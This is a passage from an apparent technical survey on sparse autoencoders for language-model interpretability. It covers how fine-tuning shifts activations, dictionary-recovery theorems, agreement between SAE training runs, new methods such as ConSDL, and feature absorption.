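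Later layers can shrink a shift too. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that the disturbed activations moved back towards the undisturbed ones over the following layers, with the component along the added vector decaying exponentially. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports regions of activation space where small changes barely affect the output. The effect of a shift may depend on its direction as well as its size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests this by comparing shifts of equal size along candidate feature directions and random directions.

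It's unclear how far these experiments carry over to fine-tuning, which also changes the later layers and selects shifts for their effect on the output. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, analysed a simplified model that treats LoRA as a low-rank disturbance of attention. They found one transition between remembering and forgetting that depends on the size of the disturbance, and another that depends on the network's depth. The shift at a given layer has to be measured, because no useful limit on it follows from the weights alone.

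### New directions in weight matrices

The weights give some idea of what kind of change to expect. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, and gives each pair a singular value that measures its strength. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared these directions before and after fine-tuning. Matrices tuned with LoRA had intruder dimensions, which are new singular vectors with large singular values and low cosine similarity to every original singular vector. Full fine-tuning produced almost none. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256 but not at rank 2,048. Reducing their singular values after training restored much of what the model had forgotten, with little loss of performance on the new task.

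Later tests confirm the effect, but its size varies widely. *VeFA* (2025) found intruders in RoBERTa-large across several language tasks, and noted that a layer with few of them can still have a large part of its update in those directions. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) used the singular values of the original matrix to predict how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. The prediction was within a factor of two 82 percent of the time, over 18 adapters and 9,840 scans of individual matrices. At rank 256, the share of matrices with intruders ranged from zero in OLMo-2 to 91 percent in Mistral. Halving the learning rate for Mistral reduced its share to 27 percent.

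Xie and Alanwar also explain why full fine-tuning differs. Its updates were spread over roughly 345 to 385 directions, which left the strongest one 100 to 200 times below the threshold. They had also hoped to use a classical theorem by Wedin that limits how far the leading singular vectors can turn, but it requires the update to be smaller than half the gap between neighbouring singular values, and none of the 9,840 scans met that condition.

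An intruder dimension is not necessarily a new atom. If the original singular vectors span the whole space, the intruder is a mixture of them, and a mixture can have a small cosine with every vector in it. An equal mixture of 768 perpendicular vectors has a cosine of only 0.036 with each. Atoms also need not line up with singular vectors, so the intruder's direction could already be an atom of the old dictionary or a sum of a few atoms.

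### From shifted activations to relearned atoms

Once the shift is measured, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem gives a result about retraining. They did not discuss fine-tuning, so what follows applies their theorem to a new case.

Run the same texts through the network before and after the update, and suppose that no activation moves by more than η. Train a new dictionary B on the updated network, and suppose that it reconstructs every new activation h′ to within ρ, using a k-sparse code w. By the triangle inequality,

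‖h − Bw‖ ≤ ‖h − h′‖ + ‖h′ − Bw‖ ≤ η + ρ.

The new dictionary therefore fits the *old* activations to within η + ρ. If the old activations are exact sparse sums h = Az that meet the theorem's conditions, B has as many atoms as A, and η + ρ is below L₂(A)/C₁, then each old atom has its own partner in B within

C₁(η + ρ),

after reordering and rescaling. If the old dictionary misses its activations by up to ρ₀, the total becomes η + ρ + ρ₀.

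Garfinkle and Hillar use the same step for noisy measurements. It also applies to fine-tuning because their theorem allows any error of limited size, random or not. The constant C₁ depends only on the old dictionary and codes, so B can come from any training method.

In the earlier example with 100 atoms and k = 2, however, the permitted total was below 0.01 percent of the longest activation's length. A shift of 9 percent is about 900 times too large, even with perfect reconstruction.

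The limit is much looser when each activation has only one active atom. If the atoms are perpendicular and all the coefficients are equal, the two dictionaries' errors and the shift can add up to 71 percent of an activation's length. If each dictionary has a 20 percent error on every activation, the 9 percent shift from layer 7 brings the total to 49 percent, which guarantees a cosine of at least 0.87 between matched atoms. The 28 percent shift from layer 22 brings it to 68 percent and guarantees a cosine of at least 0.73. However, these shifts are averages, and the corollary requires the largest shift.

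When η = 0, the corollary covers two dictionary training runs on the same network. If their results disagree, either the conditions fail or C₁(ρ + ρ₀) is large.

### Rotations and changes of scale

Suppose fine-tuning rotates every activation in the same way, so that h′ = Uh for a single rotation U. The new dictionary is UA, and the codes are unchanged. Rotations preserve length, so

‖UAz‖ = ‖Az‖

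for every code z. The spark, the coherence, the RIP constants and C₁ all keep their values, and the new dictionary is exactly as identifiable as the old one.

Herman and Strohmer also mention rotation as a large change that leaves the RIP constant unchanged, but they write it as AU. The argument holds for UA, whereas AU mixes the atoms with one another and can change the constant.

A frozen encoder can still fail completely if U turns every vector by 90 degrees, because each old atom is then perpendicular to its new version and the encoder selects atoms by interference alone. If U turns every vector by 16 degrees, which corresponds to the cosine of 0.96 at layer 22, an old atom misses about 8 percent of the squared length of its new version. A relearned dictionary would differ from the old one by the same angles, so a low matched cosine would not mean that the features had changed their relations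 to one another. Researchers can estimate U from the paired activations and undo it before comparing atoms.

It's doubtful that fine-tuning applies a common rotation to the residual stream. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found that post-training rotates the input and output singular vectors of each matrix in nearly the same way. When they undid the rotation on one side only, a maths model's score on grade-school problems fell from 85 percent to zero. Applying the matching rotation brought it back to 84.5 percent. But each matrix has its own rotation, whereas a common rotation would require every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to share one U.

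Reconstruction can also hide a rotation. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, analysed a linear autoencoder, which describes activations with k perpendicular directions and no sparsity. Freezing it adds a reconstruction error between

gap · Σ sin²θⱼ and range · Σ sin²θⱼ,

where the θⱼ are the angles between the old subspace and the best new one. The gap is the difference in variance between the weakest direction inside the new subspace and the strongest outside it, and the range is the difference between the largest and smallest variance in any direction. For a 10-degree turn of one direction, sin²θ is only 0.03. If the directions turn *within* the subspace, the angles are zero and so is the added error, but the code for each activation can be completely different. An SAE has less freedom than this, since sparsity rules out most such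 turns when the dictionary is identifiable.

A change of scale, such as shrinking every activation by 5 percent, changes the coefficients but not the directions of the atoms. The effect on a frozen SAE depends on its encoder. In the earlier example with h = (3, 0.52, 0.50), a TopK encoder without offsets keeps the same two atoms, but a JumpReLU encoder with thresholds of 0.51 drops the atom whose coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0.494.

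Herman and Strohmer's upper bound on the RIP constant is exact when the change in the dictionary is a positive multiple of the dictionary itself. The theorem's worst case is therefore a uniform stretch, which changes no atom's direction.

He and Cao found that fine-tuning multiplies most singular values by nearly the same factor, which they interpret as a change in how sharply attention concentrates on particular tokens. This common factor doesn't rescale the activations uniformly, because the residual stream also contains the token embeddings that the layers add to.

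### Moved atoms and new combinations

The theorems best describe changes that move the atoms separately and by small amounts. The corollary bounds how far the relearned atoms can be from the old ones, and the margins determine whether a frozen encoder keeps the same supports.

Fine-tuning can also leave every atom unchanged but change which ones activate. For example, after training on legal text, a model's atom for contracts might activate in more contexts. The old dictionary is still correct, and a frozen SAE should recover the new codes as accurately as the old ones.

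The corollary nevertheless fails here, because replacing atoms moves activations far. If 40 perpendicular atoms are active with equal coefficients, replacing one of them shifts the activation by √(2/40), or 22 percent of its length. Replacing one or two atoms out of 40 would produce about the 28 percent shift seen at layer 22. The size of a shift therefore does not show whether the atoms moved or the old atoms were combined in new ways. The uniqueness theorem can still be applied directly to the new activations, and it identifies the same atoms if the sets of active atoms vary enough.

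That last condition can fail if two atoms become active only together. Suppose refusal training makes an atom for harmful requests and one for apologies active on the same tokens. The singleton intersection property then fails, as it did for the grid of nine atoms without its columns. If the coefficients vary independently, the new activations determine only the plane that the two atoms span. For perpendicular atoms, retraining the dictionary could return a pair rotated by 45 degrees in that plane, with a cosine of 0.71 to the originals. If the coefficients have a fixed ratio, one atom can replace both.

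The frozen dictionary doesn't have this problem, because it learned the two directions while they still appeared separately. This is consistent with the corollary. A text that used to activate only one of the atoms now activates both, and if the two are perpendicular, the shift is at least as large as the coefficient of the added atom. The corollary applies only if that coefficient is small.

### A rare new atom

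Suppose fine-tuning's only change is to add an atom that the old dictionary lacks. The atom appears on one token in 10,000, with a coefficient of 0.5, and is perpendicular to everything else in those tokens' activations. Those activations have length one, measured from their mean.

The largest shift η is 0.5, but only one token in 10,000 shifts, so the average squared shift is 0.25/10,000, or 0.000025. If the frozen dictionary misses the new component entirely, an FVU of 0.16 rises to 0.160025, too small a change for an ordinary evaluation to detect. But with a misfit of 20 percent for each dictionary, the total in the corollary is 0.9, above the limit of 0.71 even in the most favorable case, so the guarantee is lost for every atom, including those that did not change.

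The old atoms could replace the new one only if the code became much less sparse. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the atom closest to a new direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with it, so adding that atom to the code recovers only about 2 percent of the missing squared length.

Leaving out the affected tokens restores most of the guarantee, because the theorem applies to any subset of the data that meets its conditions, and η is zero on the remaining tokens. If the relearned dictionary has one more atom than the old one and fits these tokens well enough, all but 39 of the old atoms in the earlier circle example still have close partners, as do all but one in the grid example. Neither result shows that the extra atom is the new feature. If the relearned dictionary has no extra atom and fits the remaining tokens well enough, all of its atoms are partners of old ones, leaving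 none for the new feature.

### What survives each change

The table assumes that the old dictionary described the network well. Reconstruction and codes refer to the frozen SAE, and atoms refer to a relearned dictionary.

| Change | Reconstruction | Codes | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rotation | Fails as the angle grows | Fail as the angle grows | Survive once the rotation is undone |
| Small separate movements | Survives, with slightly more error | Survive if the margins are wide enough | Survive to within C₁(η + ρ), if the conditions hold |
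| Same atoms on other inputs | Survives | Change, and correctly so | Survive if the supports still vary enough |
| Two atoms always active together | Survives | Change where only one was active before | Only the plane or a single mixture survives |
| Rare new atom | Survives on average, fails where the new atom is active | Survive where the new atom is absent | Old atoms mostly survive; the new one may be missed |
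| Change of scale | Survives with TopK; thresholds can drop or add atoms | Coefficients rescale; supports can change at thresholds | Survive |

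## Do sparse autoencoders trained on real models meet the conditions?

The true dictionary of a real language model is unknown, so we can't check directly whether an SAE has found it. But if the activations determine the dictionary, two SAEs trained on the same unchanged network should agree, and we can test whether they do. This comparison is also the control for any claim that fine-tuning changed the atoms.

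### Agreement between runs

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the atoms of two SAEs once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. An atom counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. On an MLP block of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 atoms shared 42 percent of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 atoms shared 30 percent.

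Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched atoms only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's atoms still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Some of these unmatched atoms had clear meanings. One, whose alignment with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. That description predicted its activity with 86.5 percent accuracy.

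Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, average the cosine over all pairs instead of counting close matches. They first tested a TopK SAE on synthetic data with 16 atoms in eight dimensions and three active at a time. Given the correct size and k, it recovered the true atoms with a mean cosine of 0.97. On Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms, two runs had a mean cosine of about 0.80, and 83 percent of the pairs were above 0.58. Random dictionaries of that size would score only about 0.15. However, Song and colleagues chose the settings for each type of SAE by how well the runs agreed, so 0.80 is probably higher than ordinary training runs would reach.

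In their synthetic tests, when the SAE had 160 atoms for 80 true ones, the learned atoms matched the true ones at 0.95 but matched each other across runs at only 0.77, because different runs used the spare atoms differently. With 80 atoms for 800 true ones, the learned atoms matched the true ones at 0.75 and each other at 0.60. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their atoms, although a larger SAE should help if current ones are too small. The extra atoms may mostly describe rare features, which are harder to learn consistently. On Pythia-160M, the rarest atoms matched at 0.51 on average and the most frequent at 0.96.

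The papers disagree about which type of SAE is most repeatable. Song and colleagues found TopK more repeatable than ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, even at equal sparsity. The largest comparison of seeds favours ReLU. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on GPT-2, along with SAEs of other types. They call an atom stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs contain an atom whose cosine similarity to it is 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5 percent do.

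| SAE | Active atoms | FVU | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.167 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.144 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At equal sparsity, the ReLU SAE is more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs less accurately. With 91 active atoms, ReLU reconstructs almost as well as TopK with 32 and is still more stable. Song and colleagues may have found the opposite because their ReLU SAE had many rarely active atoms, which lower the average stability over the whole dictionary.

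Starting weights also affect the comparison. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so matches between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting weights. A relearned dictionary that starts from the old one's random weights could match it partly for the same reason, so both the relearned dictionary and the control run need new seeds.

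### Reconstruction settles first

Some of the disagreement comes from stopping training too early. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the agreement between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. That random baseline is about 0.30 in 128 dimensions, twice the baseline for the Pythia dictionaries above, so the same cosine is weaker evidence of agreement in a smaller space.

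*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more extreme case. When training reuses a limited set of stored activations, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5 percent of the random value. Longer training raises that similarity, but agreement between the codes lags behind.

Language models show the same delay. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million activations had reconstruction very close to the reference's. Under Paulo and Belrose's definition, however, a BatchTopK SAE shared only 2 percent of its atoms with the reference at 5 million activations, 17 percent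 at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million.

Even these figures may be too high. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples have the same index in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 atoms, that is very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same weights.

More training does not remove the disagreement entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable atoms levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion training tokens, ten times the amount they usually used.

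### Which atoms come back

The reconstruction and the model's predictions depend mostly on the stable atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable atoms from the codes and measured the effect, then did the same with four times as many unstable atoms, because unstable atoms are active less often. Removing the unstable atoms barely affected the reconstruction or the predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more harm.

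The unstable atoms also tended to respond to surface features of the text. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 percent of the unstable atoms and 11 percent of the stable ones. This pattern is reassuring for research on a model's general behaviour, but less so for monitoring for something rare.

The unstable atoms differ from run to run but together span much the same space. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run describe the unstable atoms of another almost as well as that run's own main directions do. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary in 32 dimensions with 80 generic atoms and 20 that lie in one plane, then trained TopK SAEs on sums of eight atoms. The SAEs recovered the generic atoms in nearly every run, but the atoms in the plane only about a quarter of the time.

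Sparse coding theory explains this result, because atoms that share a plane give the dictionary a spark of 3, far too low for codes with eight active atoms. The data still contain some information about the individual directions, because on some inputs only one atom in the plane is active. Gerasimov and colleagues clustered these examples and partly recovered the true atoms that ordinary training had missed.

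Crowding less clearly explains the unstable atoms in GPT-2. About 1,600 of them occupy an effective 450 to 500 dimensions, or three to four per dimension. The roughly 8,600 stable atoms occupy about 620 dimensions, or 14 per dimension, so by this measure they are more crowded than the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one mechanism and allow that there may be others.

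To judge whether fine-tuning removed an atom, it helps to know how often that atom returns when the network is unchanged. A stable atom has at most about a 5 percent chance of being absent from a new run, so up to 430 of the 8,600 stable atoms could be absent from one relearned dictionary by chance. At most about 20 would be absent from both of two independently relearned dictionaries, so atoms absent from both are much better evidence that fine-tuning changed something.

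### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Even perfect agreement between dictionaries would not guarantee the same codes. Nelson and colleagues' impossibility theorem, mentioned earlier, rests on a dictionary with k perpendicular atoms e₁, …, eₖ and two more in the plane of the last two:

(eₖ₋₁ + κeₖ)/√(1 + κ²) and (κeₖ₋₁ + eₖ)/√(1 + κ²),

where κ is between 0 and 1. Any further atoms lie in the space that e₁, …, eₖ span. Every reconstruction is therefore a point in that space, and two different supports can produce it exactly. One consists of the k perpendicular atoms, and the other replaces the last two of these with the two extra atoms. For k = 2 and κ = 1/2, for example, the point (1, 1) has coefficients of 1 on the perpendicular pair and about 0.75 on the other pair.

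For any encoder for this dictionary, a linear map can rewrite the codes on either support without changing any reconstruction. Whenever the reconstruction has a component in the shared plane, the two rewritten codes have different supports, so at least one differs from the original code. The theorem assumes a continuous encoder, but the proof uses this only to show that the new encoder is also continuous. The argument therefore also covers TopK encoders, which are discontinuous.

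This dictionary is an extreme case because its atoms span only k dimensions and its spark is 3. Trained SAEs need not share these defects.

In practice, codes agree less well than atoms. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and found a matched cosine similarity of 0.813 between runs but a support overlap of only 0.398, or about 23 atoms in common with k = 40. Some of this gap must come from the atoms, because an average cosine of 0.813 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees.

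### Approximate RIP

The classical RIP has to hold for every set of 2k atoms, including sets that no text ever activates. Nelson and colleagues define an approximate RIP that covers only observed supports. For every code u on the combined supports of any two inputs, the squared length of Au must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of u. This is much weaker than the classical condition, and any guarantee based on it applies only to the kind of data used to measure it.

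They also give a score that is easy to compute. Let λ₁, …, λₛ be the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix for a set of s atoms of length one. Their average is 1, and the score is their mean squared distance from 1:

(1/s) · Σ(λᵢ − 1)² = (1/s) · Σ cos²(aᵢ, aⱼ), with the second sum over all ordered pairs i ≠ j.

The score adds up the squared cosines between each atom and the others in the set, then averages these sums over the atoms. Combining the supports of all pairs of inputs would take too long, so Nelson and colleagues use the 2k atoms with the largest encoder values on a single input. This is a demanding test because these atoms tend to point in similar directions.

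For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the expected score is 79/768, or 0.103. The SAEs trained on data from a random dictionary scored between 0.098 and 0.106. The TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, so its atoms that respond to the same input are more alike than random directions.

The typical distance of an eigenvalue from 1 is the square root of 0.183, or about 0.43. The largest distance cannot be smaller than this, so δ is at least about 0.43, which is above the classical threshold of 0.414 for basis pursuit. The true value is probably much higher, because for random atoms the typical distance is only 0.32 but the largest, as calculated earlier, is about 0.75.

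Adding the score to the training loss lowered the score from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the random level. The typical distance fell to 0.34, but by the same comparison the largest is probably still around 0.75. The regulariser removes most of the extra similarity between active atoms, but the dictionary is still not close to meeting the conditions for the classical guarantees.

### Opposing atoms

Most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, so they need two atoms to represent both signs of a direction. A dictionary may then contain an atom a and another close to −a. Such a pair raises the coherence to almost 1, which makes the coherence theorem nearly useless.

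Opposing atoms can also violate the approximate RIP. If one input activates an atom and another input activates an opposite or nearly opposite atom, the combined support contains both. A cosine of −0.9 between the two atoms makes δ at least 0.9, and exact opposites make δ equal to 1, which the condition does not allow.

This overstates the practical problem. When coefficients are non-negative, two exactly opposite atoms allow a second code only by adding the same amount to both coefficients, as with the three colours in a plane. If a code uses only one of the two atoms, the opposite atom doesn't make it harder to recover.

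Nelson and colleagues avoid the issue by using signed TopK, which keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values. On Pythia-160M, this raised the matched cosine similarity from 0.813 to 0.873 and the support overlap from 0.398 to 0.631. It isn't obvious that removing opposing atoms explains the gain. The score ranks encoder values by absolute size, so it should detect both members of an opposing pair, yet it was 0.183 with and without signs.

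### How small the reconstruction error must be

The main positive result, Theorem 3.6 in Nelson and colleagues' paper, guarantees that two SAEs agree on both atoms and codes. Besides the approximate RIP with some δ below 1, it requires three things:

- For every atom, there are two observed supports that have only that atom in common. No two atoms may always appear together.
- The codes on each observed support vary in all k directions. A number ζ measures this variation. It is the smallest singular value of a matrix whose columns are k codes on the same support.
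- On every input, both SAEs have a reconstruction error of at most

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

Up to order and sign, each atom is then within 2ρ of its partner, where

ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k · ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)).

If no activation is longer than B, the two codes for an activation are within

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k · ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ).

As in Garfinkle and Hillar's proof, the argument first matches the subspaces that the supports span, then matches the atoms where those subspaces intersect.

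If k = 40, δ = 0.43 and activations have length one, the error of the Pythia-160M SAE must stay below 0.0032ζ. Since ζ cannot exceed the length of any code, which is at most about 1.33, this limit is at most 0.43 percent of the activation's length. The measured squared error of 0.166 corresponds to an error of about 41 percent, nearly 100 times this limit. Better conditioning would hardly help, because even perpendicular atoms would raise the limit to only 0.7 percent.

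At the limit, the theorem guarantees a cosine of at least 0.93 between matched atoms. Its bound on the distance between codes is about 4.2, which is uninformative because two codes of length 1.33 can be at most 2.66 apart. A useful guarantee for the codes requires an even smaller error.

These figures are generous because they assume the largest possible ζ. For a dictionary of this size, the proof guarantees only a ζ below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰. It requires k varied codes that also share a support in the *other* SAE, and the activations could belong to any of about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports. Nelson and colleagues discovered this requirement after publication, when they translated their proofs into the proof checker Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra. Their original assumption was too weak because it required only k varied codes on a support of the first SAE. The repaired theorem assumes that the codes on each support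 fill a region of positive volume with positive density.

### What each change to the SAE did

Nelson and colleagues made three cumulative changes to TopK. They first allowed signed coefficients, then added the regulariser, then replaced the single encoder pass with five steps that each correct the previous code. The synthetic data come from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. Overlap refers to the supports from different runs, computed with either the SAE's own encoder or orthogonal matching pursuit on the learned dictionary.

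| Data and SAE | Squared error | Score | Matched cosine | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic, signed | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, with regulariser | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, five steps | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
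| Pythia, signed | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia, with regulariser | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia, five steps | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The five-step encoder solves the problem almost completely on synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, it gives the best reconstruction but the least consistent supports. The same happened on the image model DINOv2, where it reduced the squared error from 0.237 to 0.191 but also lowered the support overlap from 0.585 to 0.356.

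Nelson and colleagues suspect that training settles on different solutions in different runs. The remaining error may also matter, because an error of 0.148 leaves plenty of room for other codes that fit equally well, unlike the final synthetic error of 0.001. A more flexible encoder can reach more of these codes.

On Pythia-160M, the regulariser makes matching pursuit more consistent, as one would expect from a better-conditioned dictionary, but the SAE's own encoder less consistent. On DINOv2, both became more consistent. Tests of whether the SAE captures known concepts would not have revealed these differences, since all four Pythia-160M versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

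### When training is the obstacle

Training runs may disagree even if the data determine the dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated a million activations from random atoms in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time, and trained SAEs of the correct size on them. The table gives the matched cosine similarity with the true dictionary when all atoms are equally frequent.

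| Number of atoms | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

At the largest size, TopK did little better than a random dictionary. ConSDL, the method Choi and colleagues propose, recovered both atoms and codes almost perfectly at every size, even when some atoms were much rarer than others. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the dictionary, but TopK training failed to use it.

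ConSDL has no encoder. For each activation, it runs 30 steps of a standard algorithm to solve the LASSO with non-negative coefficients, much as in Gribonval and colleagues' theorem. It keeps the support and refits the coefficients without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage the penalty caused. It then updates the atoms, with an extra penalty on pairs that are active together and point in similar directions.

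Across two language models and two image models, ConSDL reached an average matched cosine similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6 percent above the average of six other SAEs but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. Its gain over the best alternative was larger for the codes, where the correlation between matched coefficients averaged 0.78, or 13.3 percent higher.

The comparison below uses activations from CLIP's image encoder and dictionaries of 12,288 atoms, with about 128 active at a time. MP-SAE builds each code by matching pursuit, and iSAE is Nelson and colleagues' signed SAE with the regulariser. Times are in microseconds per activation on an H100 GPU and exclude running CLIP.

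| Method | Matched cosine | Coefficient correlation | Training time | Encoding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.525 | 0.417 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| TopK | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| iSAE | 0.683 | 0.588 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| MP-SAE | 0.694 | 0.276 | 6.15 | 29.01 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.744 | 8.77 | 8.04 |

ConSDL takes about ten times as long to train as TopK. Speeds measured on Pythia-160M were similar, and at those speeds ConSDL adds about 80 minutes to a run of 500 million tokens, which is manageable for a small model. Choi and colleagues did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

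Duplicate atoms can make a method look more repeatable than it is. On Pythia-160M, leaving out the penalty on similar atoms raised the matched cosine similarity from 0.81 to 0.84, but about 3,200 of the 12,288 atoms were then near-copies of others. Liu reports that resetting inactive atoms during training also gave a misleading result, with agreement between dictionaries rising to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then falling below the level reached without resets.

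### Anchoring and pooling atoms

Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE (2025) restricts the atoms instead of changing how the codes are computed. Each atom must lie in the convex hull of the activations, so it is a weighted average of real data points. In practice, the method builds the atoms from cluster centres that summarise the activations. This leaves much less room for different runs to diverge, but the learned dictionary cannot include a direction outside the hull. Song and colleagues note that such constraints may trade representational power for stability. Choi and colleagues tried to include the archetypal SAE in their comparison but could not get it to train stably in their settings.

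Another option is to train several ordinary SAEs and keep the atoms they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from many runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 atoms that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but some of the chosen atoms became less stable. The method requires several full training runs to produce one dictionary, although a modest number was enough to remove most of the unstable atoms.

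None of these methods was designed to keep codes stable when the network changes, and ConSDL's refitting step may make codes less stable. Refitting removes the shrinkage that keeps a LASSO coefficient from jumping when its atom becomes active. If the atoms are perpendicular, the refitted code is the same as that of a JumpReLU SAE with every threshold equal to λ.

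## Which assumptions about a model's features fail?

Better training can find the right dictionary only if the activations are built from one. The recovery theorems assume that each activation is very close to a sparse sum of fixed directions, and that these directions occur in varied combinations. These assumptions are all doubtful for language models, and in several cases the dictionary with the lowest training loss is provably not the true one.

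### When one feature implies another

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires that the supports containing an atom have no other atom in common. Any feature that implies another breaks this condition. The word "short" starts with S, so the atom for "short" never appears without the atom for "starts with S".

Suppose the atoms a₁ for "starts with S" and a₂ for "short" are perpendicular unit vectors. In a toy data set, 20 percent of tokens start with S but are not the token "short", and their activation is a₁. Another 5 percent are "short", with activation a₁ + a₂. An alternative dictionary keeps a₁ but replaces a₂ with b = (a₁ + a₂)/√2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

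| | True dictionary | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Code for "short" | 1 on a₁ and 1 on a₂ | √2 on b |
| Active atoms per token, on average | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sum of coefficients per token, on average | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The alternative dictionary is sparser by both measures. Its atom for "starts with S" has exactly the right direction but is inactive on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They trained an SAE on four perpendicular features. It recovered all four when the features were independent, but learned the alternative when two were related in this way. They also prove that the sum of coefficients decreases throughout a gradual change from the true dictionary to the alternative. Their proof lets the absorbing atom grow to length √2, which exaggerates the decrease, but the sum still decreases throughout if every atom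 has length one.

The implication doesn't have to be strict. If coefficients can be negative, the alternative has fewer active atoms on average whenever a₂ appears with a₁ more often than without it. Chanin and colleagues simulated a narrower feature that appeared with the broader one 95 percent of the time, and found that the broader feature's coefficient dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were active. In another simulation, where the implication was strict but the broader feature varied in strength, the coefficient dropped to 0.22, which a monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would miss.

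The same thing happens in real SAEs. In one Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, an atom that identifies words starting with S is inactive on "short", while another atom responds to that word. The second atom has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction a probe uses for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main atom's cosine. But it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing that direction from the second atom removed most of the atom's effect on the model's spelling. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main atom is weakened but still active.

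*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves something more general about dictionary learning with the ReLU penalty and non-negative codes. For two atoms, −cos(a₁, a₂) must lie within the range of

(z₂ − m)/m

over the inputs on which a₁ is inactive, where m is the average of z₂ over all inputs. If z₂ is sometimes zero and sometimes at least 2m on those inputs, the range covers −1 to 1, and any angle is possible. But if a₂ is never active without a₁, the only value is −1, so the cosine must be 1 and the atoms must be identical. A dictionary with separate atoms for "dog" and "labrador", each active whenever its feature is present, is therefore never even a local minimum.

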